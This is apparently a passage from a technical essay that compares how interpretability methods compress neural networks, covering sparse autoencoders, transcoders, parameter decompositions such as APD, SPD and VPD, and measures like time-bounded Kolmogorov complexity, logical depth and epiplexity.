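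A random network hasn't learned anything, so the structure must come from somewhere else. Heap and colleagues suggest that text is already a sparse mixture of many things and random layers preserve this, or that the layers create sparse structure themselves. But they found that latents in the later layers of trained networks responded to a wider variety of tokens, while those in random networks mostly continued to respond to one or a few. An autoencoder can therefore pick up something the network learned in training, but the average score doesn't show it.

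Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the autoencoder instead of the network. On a layer of Gemma-2-2B, with dictionaries of 73,728 latents, they started from random directions and let training move each one only slightly. With one common type of autoencoder, this captured 79% of the variance, compared with 85% after ordinary training. With another, descriptions of the latents were 88% accurate, compared with 90%. When they kept the directions fixed, the variance captured fell to 58%, but some other scores stayed surprisingly high, since a few of the tens of thousands of random directions will be close to almost anything one looks for.

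They also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time and some much more common than others. Three of the four types of autoencoder they tested captured about 71% of the variance but found only 7–9% of the features, nearly all common ones. The fourth type found 43% of the features. So a dictionary can encode activations fairly well even when most of its entries don't match any of the features that generated them.

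Completely random directions are a problem for description length. A short program with a seed can generate all 73,728 of them, so the receiver doesn't need the decoder's 1.4 billion bits. On a small dataset, this could easily give a shorter total description than a trained dictionary, even though the directions contain no information about the network. Counting computation has less of this problem, because a random dictionary takes as much work to search as a trained one, and a crosscoder proof would also have to account for its interactions and its larger errors.

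Korznikov and colleagues didn't test transcoders or crosscoders, and they present their results as a criticism of the scores rather than of sparse autoencoders themselves. A transcoder has to predict a layer's output from its input, so it could be harder to imitate with random parts. Somebody should check this, because the case for compressing computation with wide dictionaries relies much more on transcoders than on autoencoders.

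### Sparse explanations can still be enormous

A dictionary that passed all of these tests could still be very large. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has pointed out that being sparse, or having a short description, doesn't make an explanation small in absolute terms. He sees good reasons to expect that a full explanation of a network can't be much shorter than the network itself. For a 10-terabyte model, the explanation would be as long as ten million copies of *Moby-Dick*. If human concepts made it a hundred times shorter, it would still be as long as 100,000 copies.

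The transcoder in the example has the same problem on a smaller scale. Labeling each of its 98,304 latents in twenty words would take nearly two million words, for one MLP in a model that is tiny by current standards. For any one token, a reader needs only the 50 labels that apply, which is a manageable thousand words or so. But those labels explain only that token. To know what the MLP might do on other inputs, the reader would need the rest.

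Compact proofs don't avoid this, because a verifier has to read every weight at least once. Gross is comfortable with that because a computer does the reading. People can also give the manual to an AI system, or look up only what they need. An audit for deception, for instance, might involve a very small part of the network. This seems right for many purposes, but finding the relevant part and showing that nothing else matters may require reading the whole manual once.

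### Networks that are sparse from the start

Another option is to avoid the replacement and train the network itself to be sparse. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) by forcing most of the weights to be zero during training, so that each neuron had only a few connections. For each of several simple tasks, they then removed as much of the network as they could without losing the ability to do the task, holding every removed part at its average activation. The remaining circuits often contained neurons for natural concepts, with a few connections that were easy to interpret.

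An MLP with 98,304 hidden units in which only one weight in 32 is nonzero has 4.7 million nonzero weights, the same number as the ordinary MLP in the example. It is 32 times wider but takes no more multiplications to run, because multiplications by zero can be skipped and there is no separate encoder. A transcoder of the same width would take more. The sparse MLP's description is somewhat longer than the ordinary MLP's, because recording the position of each nonzero weight takes about 6.4 bits on top of the weight itself.

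Gao and colleagues found that making a network's weights sparser made it more interpretable but less capable, and that larger models offered a better trade-off between the two. They had difficulty keeping the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Studying a sparse network also explains only that network. To explain a dense network that is already trained, one would have to find the sparse structure in its existing weights, if there is any.

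## What do methods that split up the weights compress?

Several researchers who used to work on sparse autoencoders now look for sparse structure in the weights of trained networks. One motivation is Bushnaq's example of a thousand animals in a fifty-dimensional space, which is a bigger problem for dictionaries than it first seems.

A dictionary of the thousand animals complicates the circuits that read attributes such as size, and a dictionary of the fifty attributes complicates the circuits that read particular animals. Putting all 1,050 directions in one dictionary doesn't solve this. The animals, each at its proper strength, already add up to the whole activation vector a(x), and so do the attributes, so including both gives 2a(x). Halving every strength corrects the sum, but then the strengths no longer match what the circuits read. A circuit that reads "elephant" now seems to get half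 its input from the elephant latent and half from the fifty attributes, and a circuit that reads size seems to get half its input from whichever animals are active. With only the animals or only the attributes in the dictionary, at least some of the circuits would look simple.

A better encoder wouldn't help, because no set of strengths that adds up to a(x) can give every circuit the variable it reads. A short, exact code for the activations can still make the computation look more complicated than it is.

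One objection is that the attributes are the real units and "elephant" is just a bundle of them, since this network can't represent an elephant separately from its attributes. Bushnaq accepts that it can't, but a circuit that stores facts about elephants still reads a single direction, which a graph of attributes would show as fifty connections. One could defend single neurons as the real units in the same way, and networks are very hard to understand neuron by neuron. The example is hypothetical, though. Bushnaq guesses that such cases are common, since a language model contains many circuits and there is no reason for them all to use the same set of directions.

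### Components that add up to the weights

Bushnaq suggests first splitting the weights into simple circuits, then seeing which directions those circuits read. The simplest piece of a weight matrix is a rank-one matrix, which has a read direction V and a write direction U. It turns the activations a into (V·a)U. One piece can read "elephant" and another "size" from the same vector. The pieces must add up to the weight matrix, but the variables they read don't have to add up to the activations.

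Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, developed the first method of this kind, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD). They treat all the weights of a network as one long vector θ and look for parameter components that sum to it:

θ = P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C

The network should need as few of these components as possible on any one input. Each component should also be simple, meaning that its matrices have a low total rank. Without the simplicity requirement, the best decomposition would be a single component that contains the entire network and is always in use.

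They derive the conditions from the minimum description length principle. Ideally, the cost of describing which components the network uses on an input x would be

L(x) = Σ (log₂ C + α · rank), summed over the components in use

where log₂ C is the number of bits needed to name a component and α is the number of bits for each unit of rank. Suppose there are 1,024 components and α is 8. Two rank-one components that the network always uses together cost 2 × (10 + 8) = 36 bits. Merged into one component of rank two, they cost 10 + 16 = 26 bits, so merging is better. If α were zero, merging would always pay, and the method would return the original network. If α were extremely large, every component would have rank one.

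This formula leaves out the bits needed to describe the components, much as MDL-SAE leaves out those for the dictionary. It gives the length of a message to someone who already has all the components, so the message can get shorter while the full list of components gets longer.

In *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition*, Sharkey, who worked on APD, told Filan that APD works on parameters, whereas sparse autoencoders work on activations. APD therefore "focuses more on the computations, rather than the results of the computations". Filan wondered why APD minimises the number of components used per forward pass instead of the total. If one input uses components 1, 3 and 5 and another uses 2, 4 and 6, APD counts three for each input, although there are six to understand.

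Sharkey replied that one does want a small total, and that training on many inputs at once favours components that different inputs can share. Filan couldn't see where in the training this pressure came from, and suggested that the argument works only if the network has a true set of mechanisms, which the components for different inputs would all move towards. Sharkey was undecided whether such a set exists or people just prefer the shortest explanation. He also said that he and his colleagues were "not fully happy" with rank as a measure of simplicity.

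### Which parts does an input need?

Counting the components in use requires a definition of use. Braun and colleagues call a component inactive on an input if removing all or part of it leaves the output unchanged, no matter which other inactive components are removed with it. A test that only removed all the inactive components at once would be much weaker. For example, if one component adds 3 to an output and another subtracts 3, removing both changes nothing, but removing either one alone changes the output, so both are in use under the stricter definition.

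The weaker test would also accept components that have nothing to do with how the original network works. Someone could take unrelated expert networks, each good at one task, and add one more component equal to the original weights minus all the experts. The components would then sum to the original weights, and a single expert would be enough for each input. Partly restoring the other components reveals the problem, because they interfere with the expert.

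APD can't test every combination, so it estimates each component's influence from gradients, which measure how the output responds to small changes in the weights. It then runs the network with only the most influential components and trains them to reproduce the original output. This worked on toy models, including one in which fifty neurons approximate a hundred functions. APD found a component for each function. When the researchers removed half of the components but kept those for the active inputs, the output changed only slightly. It changed much more when they removed the components for the active inputs.

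The method took too much compute to use on larger networks, since every component has as many parameters as the whole network. Users also had to choose in advance how many components an input should use, and the method worked only for a narrow range of choices.

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) addressed both problems in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*. Their method, SPD, splits each weight matrix into rank-one parts from the start. For a 768 by 3,072 matrix, each part takes 3,840 numbers to describe, compared with 2.4 million for a full matrix of that size. The number of parts can exceed the rank of the matrix, so a layer can hold more circuits than it has dimensions. The parts can later be grouped into larger components that span several matrices.

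SPD also replaces the gradients with a learned prediction. For each part and each input, a small network predicts a causal importance g between 0 and 1. Training then multiplies the part by a random mask:

mask = g + (1 − g) · r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A part with g = 1 always stays fully on. A part with g = 0 can end up anywhere between off and fully on, and a part with g = 0.6 gets a mask of at least 0.6. The masked network has to reproduce the original output, while a penalty pushes every g towards zero. The importance can therefore stay low only if the part really is removable. SPD recovered the known mechanisms in all the toy models the researchers tried, including two that were too difficult for APD.

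### Looking for the worst combination

Random masks turned out to be too weak a test for language models, because they test typical combinations of parts and a bad combination may almost never come up by chance. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq and colleagues introduced adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), which also searches for the masks that do the most damage. When they trained a decomposition without this search, an adversary could find masks that made the model's predictions worse than random.

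VPD writes each weight matrix as

W = U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + … + U_CV_Cᵀ + Δ

where Δ is whatever the parts leave out. Training minimises a weighted sum of five losses:

0.5 · adversarial + 0.5 · random + 0.0002 · importance + 0.0001 · frequency + 10⁷ · remainder

The adversarial and random losses measure how far the masked model's predictions diverge from the original's, with the values of r chosen by an optimiser or at random. The remainder loss is the average squared entry of Δ. The other two depend on the causal importances:

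importance = Σ gᵖ

frequency = Σ gᵖ · log₂(1 + n)

Both sums run over all the parts, and training averages them over the positions in a batch of text. For each part, n is the sum of gᵖ over the whole batch, which is roughly the number of positions that need the part. The exponent p falls from 2 to 0.4 during training, which brings the sum of gᵖ closer to a plain count.

The frequency loss is included because low rank doesn't guarantee simplicity. Bushnaq and colleagues mention a theoretical construction with 64 circuits in groups of eight, where the eight circuits in each group sum to a rank-one matrix. The importance loss doesn't favor separating them, because only one circuit is active at a time and the network needs one part either way.

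Suppose one part serves two unrelated circuits, each active at a different 250 of the 1,000 positions in a batch. Splitting the part in two leaves the importance loss at 500 uses, but lowers the frequency loss, before averaging, from 500 × log₂ 501 (about 4,484) to 500 × log₂ 251 (about 3,986). Training with VPD will therefore favor two parts, even though the list of parts gets longer and no input uses fewer parts.

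Bushnaq and colleagues justify the logarithm by the precision with which one would have to store each part. Rounding a part's numbers causes an error every time the network uses it, so a part in frequent use needs more precise numbers to keep the total error below a fixed limit. If the damage grows with the nth power of the rounding error, the bits needed for each number are

b ≈ (1/n) · log₂(number of uses) + constant

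If the damage grows with the square of the rounding error, a part that the network uses four times as often needs one more bit per number. The loss multiplies these bits by how often people have to read them. This argument assumes that all parts are equally sensitive to rounding, and Bushnaq and colleagues chose this form of the loss largely because it worked in experiments. The argument also concerns only the length of the parts in bits, and an extra bit of precision doesn't add a step to the forward pass.

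### What gets shorter

They applied VPD to the same four-layer language model they tested transcoders on. It has 67 million parameters, of which 28.3 million are in the 24 matrices they decomposed. They allowed 38,912 parts, of which 9,972 were still alive at the end, meaning their average importance was above one in a million. On average, each position in the text needed 205 parts, or about nine per matrix.

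A rank-one part of an MLP matrix takes 3,840 numbers to store, and a rank-one part of an attention matrix takes 1,536. We can use these sizes to estimate what VPD has compressed.

| What one writes down | Numbers |
|---|---|
| The original matrices | 28.3 million |
| All 38,912 possible parts | 121 million |
| The 9,972 live parts | 15 to 38 million |
| The 205 parts in use at one position | 0.3 to 0.8 million |
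| The network that predicts which parts are in use | about 540 million |

The ranges depend on how many parts belong to the MLPs. Together, the live parts in all four layers take up roughly as much space as the original weights, so VPD doesn't clearly compress the model. It does compress the set of weights used at one position, which is 36 to 90 times smaller than the full set.

The second layer is an exception. Its 386 live attention parts and 462 live MLP parts together hold 2.4 million numbers, compared with the layer's 7.1 million weights. The live parts therefore seem to compress the weights, but they can't reproduce the layer exactly. The query matrix has only 15 live parts, so their sum has a rank of at most 15 out of a possible 768, and the dead parts and Δ have to supply the rest. Bushnaq and colleagues also suspect that something went wrong in this layer, because its parts interact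 unusually often.

Finding which 205 parts to use takes far more work than using only those parts saves. Applying them takes about one multiplication per number, so 0.3 to 0.8 million instead of 28.3 million. But the network that predicts the importances is a transformer with eight layers, each much wider than the layers of the original model. It needs the activations that enter all 24 matrices, so the original model has to run first. Together, the network and the original model take about twenty times as many multiplications as the original model alone. A wide transcoder has the same problem with its encoder, although it doesn't need the activations of later layers.

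It is reasonable to treat the predictor as a laboratory instrument and leave it out of the explanation if the explanation is only meant to help someone understand a computation that has already happened. But if the explanation must also predict what the network will do on a new input, it needs a rule for choosing the parts. At the moment the only such rule is the predictor itself, a network nineteen times as large as the weights it selects from.

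### How much of the model survives

With all the parts switched on and only Δ missing, the model's loss rises from 2.71 to 2.72. The original model had reached a loss of 2.72 after 82% of its training compute, so this small increase is equivalent to losing the last 18%. The earlier figures of 8% to 27% are for masked parts, and the 27% comes from random masks.

Using exactly the parts with an importance above zero gives a figure of 11.8%. This is the figure to compare with the 205 parts, since both use the same definition. A description with about 1–3% as many numbers as the original matrices therefore predicts text about as well as the model did after an eighth of its training. Random masks do better because they leave many supposedly unimportant parts partly switched on, and those parts evidently still contribute something.

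The adversarial results are worse. Bushnaq and colleagues used an optimiser to search for damaging masks and measured the divergence between the masked and original predictions, which is zero when the two agree. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps of search, 3.8 after 80 and 25 after 160. Assigning equal probability to all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary would give a divergence of at most 10.8, so removing "unimportant" parts can make the model's predictions much worse than uniform guessing.

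The strict definition of use allows explanations of different inputs to be combined. If one position needs the set of parts S₁ and another needs S₂, a network containing both sets should still give the right output at both positions. One could then move from explaining single sentences to explaining a whole behaviour, such as closing brackets, and eventually the whole model. Without this property, one could invent a separate component for every input and end up with a lookup table.

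Bushnaq and colleagues don't want complete robustness either. In a network with many circuits in superposition, each inactive circuit adds a little noise, and most of it cancels. An adversary could stop the cancellation by removing only the circuits whose noise is negative, which is the same difficulty that worst-case bounds cause for proofs. In their tests, they partly prevent this by making the adversary use the same values of r throughout a batch, so it can't tune them to one input. They also propose counting a decomposition as robust enough if it survives the removals people would actually want to make. This seems sensible for editing a model, but it is less reassuring for an audit, where the auditor may not know in advance which combinations matter.

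Editing the weights gives some direct evidence that the model uses these parts. On a prompt where the model had to close an angle bracket, it gave the right symbol a probability of 0.547. Removing one MLP part from the original weights reduced this to 0.158, removing another reduced it to 0.243, and removing both reduced it to 0.046. In another test, changing the write direction of a part that responds to the start of an emoticon made the model complete emoticons as surprised faces. The researchers had picked an easy case for this test, and ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples produced the same change with fewer side effects.

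VPD's set of parts may not be the only good one. Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition from different random starting points and matched each part to its closest counterpart. The read and write directions had an average similarity of about 0.5, where 1 would mean identical, compared with about 0.8 for latents from ordinary transcoders. They doubt that a single correct decomposition exists, since a network may have many equally good ones. If so, several short descriptions of the same network could be accurate.

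### Which description should be short?

For each forward pass, sparse dictionaries give a short description of the activations, and VPD gives a short description of the weights that matter. Bushnaq and colleagues want a short description of the computation, including the non-linear steps that turn one set of activations into the next. They call the description length of the weights in use "merely a proxy measure" for the description length of the computation, and they have no reason to think that rank and frequency are the best proxies.

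The proxy could fail when parts interact. Suppose a layer in each of two networks uses ten parts of 3,840 numbers, or 38,400 in total. In the first network, each part writes to its own group of neurons, so a reader can follow ten separate calculations. In the second, all ten parts write to the same neurons and interact there, like the latents in a crosscoder proof. The second network is much harder to explain because what each part does depends on the other nine.

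The graphs in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* don't include this information. They are attribution graphs, which record how strongly one part influenced another on a particular input, and they can't be used to calculate the model's output without the model. A full explanation would be a computational graph, in which each step can be calculated from the steps before it. The linear steps should be fairly easy to add. Most of the difficulty is in the MLP neurons and attention heads, where many parts can interact.

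The interactions may be manageable. If a network stores the location of the Eiffel Tower and a method for adding months in the same layer, training should discourage the two circuits from disturbing each other. Bushnaq and colleagues checked how often two parts are important at the same position and write strongly to the same neurons. In the first layer, most pairs interacted far less by this measure than a part interacts with itself. Many of the larger interactions were within groups of related parts or came from a few parts that interact with almost everything. They call the measure crude, and it doesn't show whether an interaction affects the output.

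A direct measure would need to count the parts, these interactions, and the rule that selects the parts. If it left out the rule, a network of 540 million weights could do much of the computation without adding to the length of the explanation.

Then there is the question of how many inputs the description should cover. VPD's method for grouping parts into larger components makes this choice explicit. Its cost is

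Σ s · (log₂ k + α · r)

where k is the number of groups, r is the number of rank-one parts in a group, and s is the number of positions that use the group. Bushnaq and colleagues imagine two readers. One already has the full list of groups and needs only log₂ k bits to identify each one in use. The other wants to understand a single position and has to read the matrices themselves, whose length grows with r. The setting α determines how much the second reader counts.

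With 9,972 parts, two equally common parts should merge when α is below 6.6 if each is in use half of the time that the other is, and when α is below about 60 if each is in use nine tenths of that time. The formula doesn't provide a value for α, so someone has to decide whether to make single cases short to read or to make the cases easy to combine. Bushnaq and colleagues didn't tune α carefully because most parts were interpretable without grouping.

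A measure with all of these additions could still be a length in bits. Bushnaq and colleagues ask for short descriptions of computational graphs, and a short description can include an instruction to repeat a step a million times.

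## How do running time and logical depth change the measure of simplicity?

Repeating a step a million times instead of ten adds fewer than 20 bits to a program, because the number one million fits into 20 bits. Kolmogorov complexity measures program length, so it includes those bits but not the time the extra steps take. Given a file locked with a 100-bit password, a few lines of code could try every possible password and print the one that opens it. That program is a very short description of the password, but no computer could finish the search. Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026), in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, argue that efficient learning therefore needs a theory of descriptions with time limits and of how hard they are to find.

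### Putting a price on time

The simplest repair is to set a time limit t, which can depend on the length of the string x:

K^t(x) = min { |p| : program p outputs x within t(|x|) steps }

Here |p| is the length of p in bits. Lu and Oliveira (2022), in *Theory and Applications of Probabilistic Kolmogorov Complexity*, also discuss a measure that Leonid Levin introduced in 1984. It has no fixed limit, and adds a charge for time instead:

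Kt(x) = min { |p| + log₂ t : program p outputs x in t steps }

Levin's measure uses the logarithm of the running time, so doubling the time adds one bit. A 1,000-bit program scores about 1,020 if it runs for a million steps and about 1,030 if it runs for a billion. *Semi-Countable Sets and their Application to Search Problems* (2019) puts the number of steps the universe has computed since the Big Bang at 10¹²³. That many steps would add about 400 bits to a program's score, as much as fifty characters of code would.

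This exchange rate makes sense when searching for a program, because each extra bit of length doubles the number of programs to try. In phase i, Levin's search runs every program p of up to i bits for 2^(i−|p|) steps. A program with a score of i finishes in phase i, after roughly 2^i total steps, so an extra bit of code delays its discovery as much as doubling its running time. Lu and Oliveira apply this to primes. If some n-bit prime has a Kt of λ, the search will find an n-bit prime in about 2^λ steps.

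Compact proofs do not count the time spent searching, and Levin's scale, |p| + log₂ t, gives very little weight to the running time they save. For Max-of-4, the cubic proof takes 2²⁵ operations instead of 2⁴⁷, which lowers log₂ t by 22 bits, the equivalent of less than three characters of code. For Max-of-20, it takes 2²⁹ instead of 2¹⁴⁸, which makes an impossible computation feasible but lowers log₂ t by only 119 bits, or about fifteen characters. The program for the cubic proof is pages longer than the one that runs every input, so running every input scores better in both cases.

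Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior turns a similar trade-off into probabilities. The older Solomonoff prior gives x the probability that a computer would print it if its program were chosen by coin tosses, so each program p for x contributes 2^(−|p|), however slow it is. In *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*, Schmidhuber argued that no reasonable prior should depend on unlimited computation. *The New AI* expresses this requirement as the postulate that the total probability of everything that takes longer than t to compute should be at most inversely proportional to t.

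Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, showed that, up to a constant factor, Schmidhuber's prior is

S(x) ≈ Σ 2^(−2|p|) / t(p, x)

where the sum runs over all programs p for x, and t(p, x) is the time p takes. (This is the same Filan who later interviewed Gross.) Their own variant has 2^(−|p|) in place of 2^(−2|p|), so an extra bit of code and a doubling of the running time each halve a program's weight. They proved that the variant satisfies the postulate. They also proved that a predictor based on it makes only a logarithmic number of errors on any fixed sequence that some program computes in polynomial time. But computing the variant exactly can take doubly exponential time, so nobody could use it directly.

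### Logical depth

These measures all treat slowness as a cost. The physicist Charles Bennett treated it as evidence that an object has a long history. A fossil is a good example, since it is hard to believe that anything but a long evolution produced it. In his 1988 paper *Logical Depth and Physical Complexity*, he defined the depth of an object as the time a computer needs to produce it from a description that contains almost no redundancy. Antunes, Bauwens and colleagues (2013), in *Sophistication vs Logical Depth*, give the definition as

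depth_s(x) = min { time(p) : p outputs x, and K(p) ≥ |p| − s }

The condition says that nobody can compress the program p by more than s bits. Bennett calls s the significance.

Without s, the definition would be useless. If any program were allowed, no string would be deep, because every string has a fast program that contains the whole string and prints it. Allowing only the shortest program would make depth depend on tiny differences in length. The shortest program for a string might take a thousand years while one three bits longer takes a second, and a slightly different programming language could reverse which is shorter.

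In *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* (2012), Bennett explains that a program that can be compressed by s bits makes s bits' worth of ad hoc assumptions. If every program that produces x in fewer than d steps can be compressed by s bits, x is d-deep with s bits of significance. This works like a statistical test, and in *Complexity in the Universe* Bennett compares believing in a quicker origin for x to believing that a fair coin came up tails s times in a row.

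Under Bennett's slow growth law, a fast deterministic process can't turn a shallow object into a deep one, and a fast random process can do so only with low probability. This is because a shallow object has a short, fast program, and adding a short, fast process to the end of it makes a short, fast program for the result. The law holds only up to a polynomial in the running time, because different computers take different times to do the same thing. For example, a flask of nutrients with one bacterium in it soon fills with bacteria, but this adds little depth because copying is easy, whereas a sterile flask would take geological time to produce bacteria.

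An object's depth can be much less than its age. Bennett's example is a rock whose isotopes show that it solidified long ago. If a computer can simulate the ageing quickly, the rock is shallow.

### Structure and noise

Sophistication also tries to measure how much structure an object has, but it is a length in bits rather than a time. The idea is to split a shortest description into a program p for the regularities and a string d for everything else:

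soph_c(x) = min { |p| : p(d) = x for some d, and |p| + |d| ≤ K(x) + c }

The program must also halt on every input, and c is the number of bits by which the description may exceed the shortest one. For example, the 1,000 coin tosses with 900 heads took about 480 bits to describe. If they have no other pattern, their sophistication is very low, because nearly all of those bits are in d and the program only has to contain the rule that heads comes up 90% of the time.

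Antunes and colleagues proved that depth and sophistication are closely related, although they measure different things. They convert a running time into bits by taking the length of the shortest program that runs at least that long and then halts. After this conversion, depth and sophistication agree up to terms that grow with the logarithm of the string's length. Very short programs can run for longer than the age of the universe before halting, so even enormous running times convert to few bits. A string can therefore have high sophistication only if its depth is greater than any physical computer could reach.

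One such string is a table showing which programs of fewer than 1,000 bits eventually halt. Its complexity is about 1,000 bits, the same as that of a random 1,000-bit string, and no feasible computation could produce it. Sophistication is also unstable. Antunes and colleagues showed that for some strings, a small increase in c lowers sophistication by three quarters of the string's length.

### An observer with limited time

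A pseudorandom generator expands a short secret seed into a long string that no fast test can distinguish from coin tosses. The string is simple by both K^t and Kt, because the generator and the seed together make a short, fast program, but someone without the seed can't predict any of it.

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, define two quantities for such an observer. Suppose X is a random source of data and T is a limit on running time. Among all programs P that can calculate probabilities and draw samples within T steps, they take the one that minimises

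|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

The epiplexity S_T(X) is the length of the best program. The second term is the time-bounded entropy H_T(X), the average number of bits still needed to write out the data given the program. Their sum is the two-part code L(H) + L(D|H) with a time limit. Finzi and colleagues proved that for a pseudorandom generator and an observer limited to polynomial time, the entropy is almost as large as for real coin tosses and the epiplexity is almost constant.

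The table compares three strings of a million decimal digits each. Epiplexity applies to sources, so the last two rows treat the random digits as draws from a fair source and each of the other two strings as the output of a source that always produces that string.

| Measure | Random digits | All zeros | First million digits of π |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | 3.3 million bits | a few hundred bits | a few thousand bits |
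| K^t, with barely time to print | 3.3 million bits | a few hundred bits | 3.3 million bits, unless there is a shortcut |
| Kt | K plus about 25 bits | K plus about 25 bits | K plus at most about 45 bits |
| Logical depth | shallow | shallow | possibly deep, but unproved |
| Sophistication | almost none | at most a few hundred bits | at most a few thousand bits |
| Epiplexity and entropy, with ample time | almost none; 3.3 million bits | a few hundred bits; none | a few thousand bits; none |
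| Epiplexity and entropy, with barely time to print | almost none; 3.3 million bits | a few hundred bits; none | almost none; 3.3 million bits, unless there is a shortcut |

The digits of π are the only example whose measured simplicity changes much when running time is limited. A very short program needs roughly 10¹³ steps to compute a million of them, while longer and cleverer programs take about a second on an ordinary computer. So even if the digits are deep, they are not very deep. Bennett used the second million digits as his example and pointed out that nobody had proved them deep, since an undiscovered program could be both short and fast.

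### What the epiplexity experiments measured

Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues trained neural networks on the data and estimated how many bits it takes to specify each trained network. Listing the weights would greatly overstate that number for a large network trained on little data. Their rough estimate is the area between the network's loss curve during training and its final loss. This area is small for random data, because the loss never falls, and for very simple data, because the loss falls at once.

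This shortcut relies on symmetry of information, the rule that describing x and then y takes as many bits as describing y and then x. The rule holds for Kolmogorov complexity, up to small terms, but it can fail when computation time is limited, as Goldberg and colleagues note. For instance, multiplying two large primes is easy, but recovering them from the product is hard. The more rigorous method, which is two to ten times slower, trains a student network on samples from a teacher network and counts the bits needed to pick out each sample given what the student already predicts. The two methods usually rank datasets in a similar order, although the shortcut's estimates are typically several times larger.

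The first experiment used cellular automata, which are rows of black and white cells that a fixed rule updates repeatedly. The networks received a random row of 64 cells and had to predict the row 48 steps later. Rule 15 produces a simple repeating pattern, and both entropy and epiplexity were low. Rule 30 produced the maximum entropy and no epiplexity, while rule 54 produced a fair amount of each. The programs for the three rules are almost the same length and take the same number of steps, so neither K nor running time explains the difference.

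A second experiment with rule 54 compared networks that predict the final row directly with networks that work through the intermediate rows. At low computing budgets, the direct networks did better, and their epiplexity rose as the budget grew. Above a certain budget, the step-by-step networks did better, and the epiplexity dropped abruptly. Finzi and colleagues think the step-by-step networks had learned the simple rule and applied it repeatedly, whereas the direct networks had to learn many facts about the patterns the rule creates. In this experiment, a longer description made up for less computation. Finzi and colleagues expect such drops to be rare in natural data, where more computation usually reveals more structure.

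In another experiment, networks trained on chess games with the moves written either before or after the final board position. It is straightforward to work out the board from the moves, but much harder to do the reverse. The harder order, with the board first, gave higher entropy and higher epiplexity. Networks trained on it were later just as good at chess puzzles and clearly better at judging which side was ahead. Among natural datasets, web text had the most epiplexity and small images had the least, because over 99% of the information in the images was unpredictable detail.

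The proven growth in epiplexity is much smaller than these measurements suggest. Finzi and colleagues prove that if one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse), epiplexity sometimes grows with the logarithm of the data's size, which is very slow. The large measured values come from particular families of networks, and a much shorter program might predict the same data equally well within the time limit.

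### Describing weights by how to train them

The weights of a network have a description that doesn't involve looking at the network. One can specify the training code, the random seed and the data, and let the reader repeat the training:

K(weights) ≤ |code| + |seed| + K(data) + constant

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without human games. The rules of chess and the learning algorithm are short, so by this formula its weights have very low complexity, although they take up megabytes. Finzi and colleagues find it absurd to conclude that AlphaZero learned almost nothing, and attribute that conclusion to the assumption of unlimited computation.

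The training recipe for a Max-of-4 network might be shorter than its weights, because a rule generates the training examples. Not counting the programming library, the recipe might be five kilobytes of code and a seed, while the 8,320 weights take about 17 kilobytes at two bytes each. For the four-layer language model, the recipe is much longer than the weights, because it includes two gigabytes of text.

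The recipe becomes short again if the reader already has the text, which any description of the full trace has to include anyway. If the network was trained on that same text, the code and the seed can replace the 56 megabytes of weights. With unlimited time, there is then almost nothing left for interpretability to compress. (The recipe also has to fix details such as the order in which the computer adds and rounds numbers, or it will produce slightly different weights.)

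But the recipe doesn't explain the network. Changing only the seed gives a different network, possibly with a different algorithm inside it. Rebuilding the network from the recipe also takes a lot of computation. Finzi and colleagues count six operations per weight per token for training, so a single pass over a billion tokens takes about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ operations, three times as many as running the finished network on the same text.

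Levin's Kt hardly penalises describing a network by its training recipe, because a full training run adds only about 57 bits. K^t excludes the recipe if t is shorter than the training run and allows it without penalty if t is longer. Epiplexity works in the same way, since its experiments describe each network by a training run that the reader must be able to replay within the time limit T.

### Are trained weights deep?

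The slow growth law, a theorem, puts an upper limit on how deep trained weights can be. If the training program is short, the weights can't be much deeper than the depth of the training data plus the running time. They could be far shallower, so a large amount of training computation doesn't guarantee deep weights.

For example, a million steps of gradient descent on a linear model can end at the same weights as a direct formula for the best fit. The long training doesn't make those weights logically deep, just as great age doesn't make Bennett's rock deep, so any substantial depth must come from the data. Nobody knows a formula that replaces training for a modern network, but that doesn't prove its weights are deep. A proof would have to show that every fast program that produces them can be compressed by many bits.

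AlphaZero is probably the best candidate for a logically deep network. Its recipe is so short that a program listing the weights can be compressed by almost its full length, which rules out the most obvious fast program but not a shorter way to train the same weights. Bennett says that lower bounds on depth are much harder to prove than upper bounds, and he connects the difficulty to unsolved problems in complexity theory. In October 2026, Goldberg and colleagues still considered it unknown whether problems that are hard in the worst case are also hard on typical inputs. Calling a particular network logically deep is therefore an analogy for now, though a reasonable one.

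Lu and Oliveira describe a theorem by Liu and Pass that one-way functions exist if and only if K^t is hard to estimate for typical random strings, where t is a fixed polynomial. So if modern encryption is secure, no fast method can reliably tell whether a string has a short, fast description. Trained weights aren't typical random strings, so the theorem doesn't show that the problem is hard for them, but we shouldn't expect a general tool that finds the shortest fast description of any network.

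A learned dictionary is deep relative to the network if every nearly shortest program that computes it from the network's weights is slow. The slow growth law again gives only an upper limit on this depth, and that limit depends on the training text and on how long the dictionary took to train. A dictionary of random directions is shallow, because a seed and a fast generator produce it. Korznikov and colleagues found that some scores stayed surprisingly high with fixed random directions, so a good score isn't evidence that a dictionary is deep.

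Depth also measures the computation that produced the weights, whereas Gross wants to shorten the computation done when the network runs, which the trace records. Bennett calls an object ambitious if it makes a computer run a long computation that eventually halts, and he points out that such an object can be completely random. The untrained networks in ARC's experiments had shallow weights, but running them on enough inputs to estimate a rare event still took a great deal of computation.

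### Time limits and proofs

The time-bounded measure K^t seems to match compact proofs more closely. K^t is the length of the shortest program that produces an output within a fixed time limit, while a compact proof uses as few steps as possible to establish a given bound on the network's performance. In both cases, storing more information can reduce computation. For example, a program can contain a table of answers, and a verifier can receive a table of hints.

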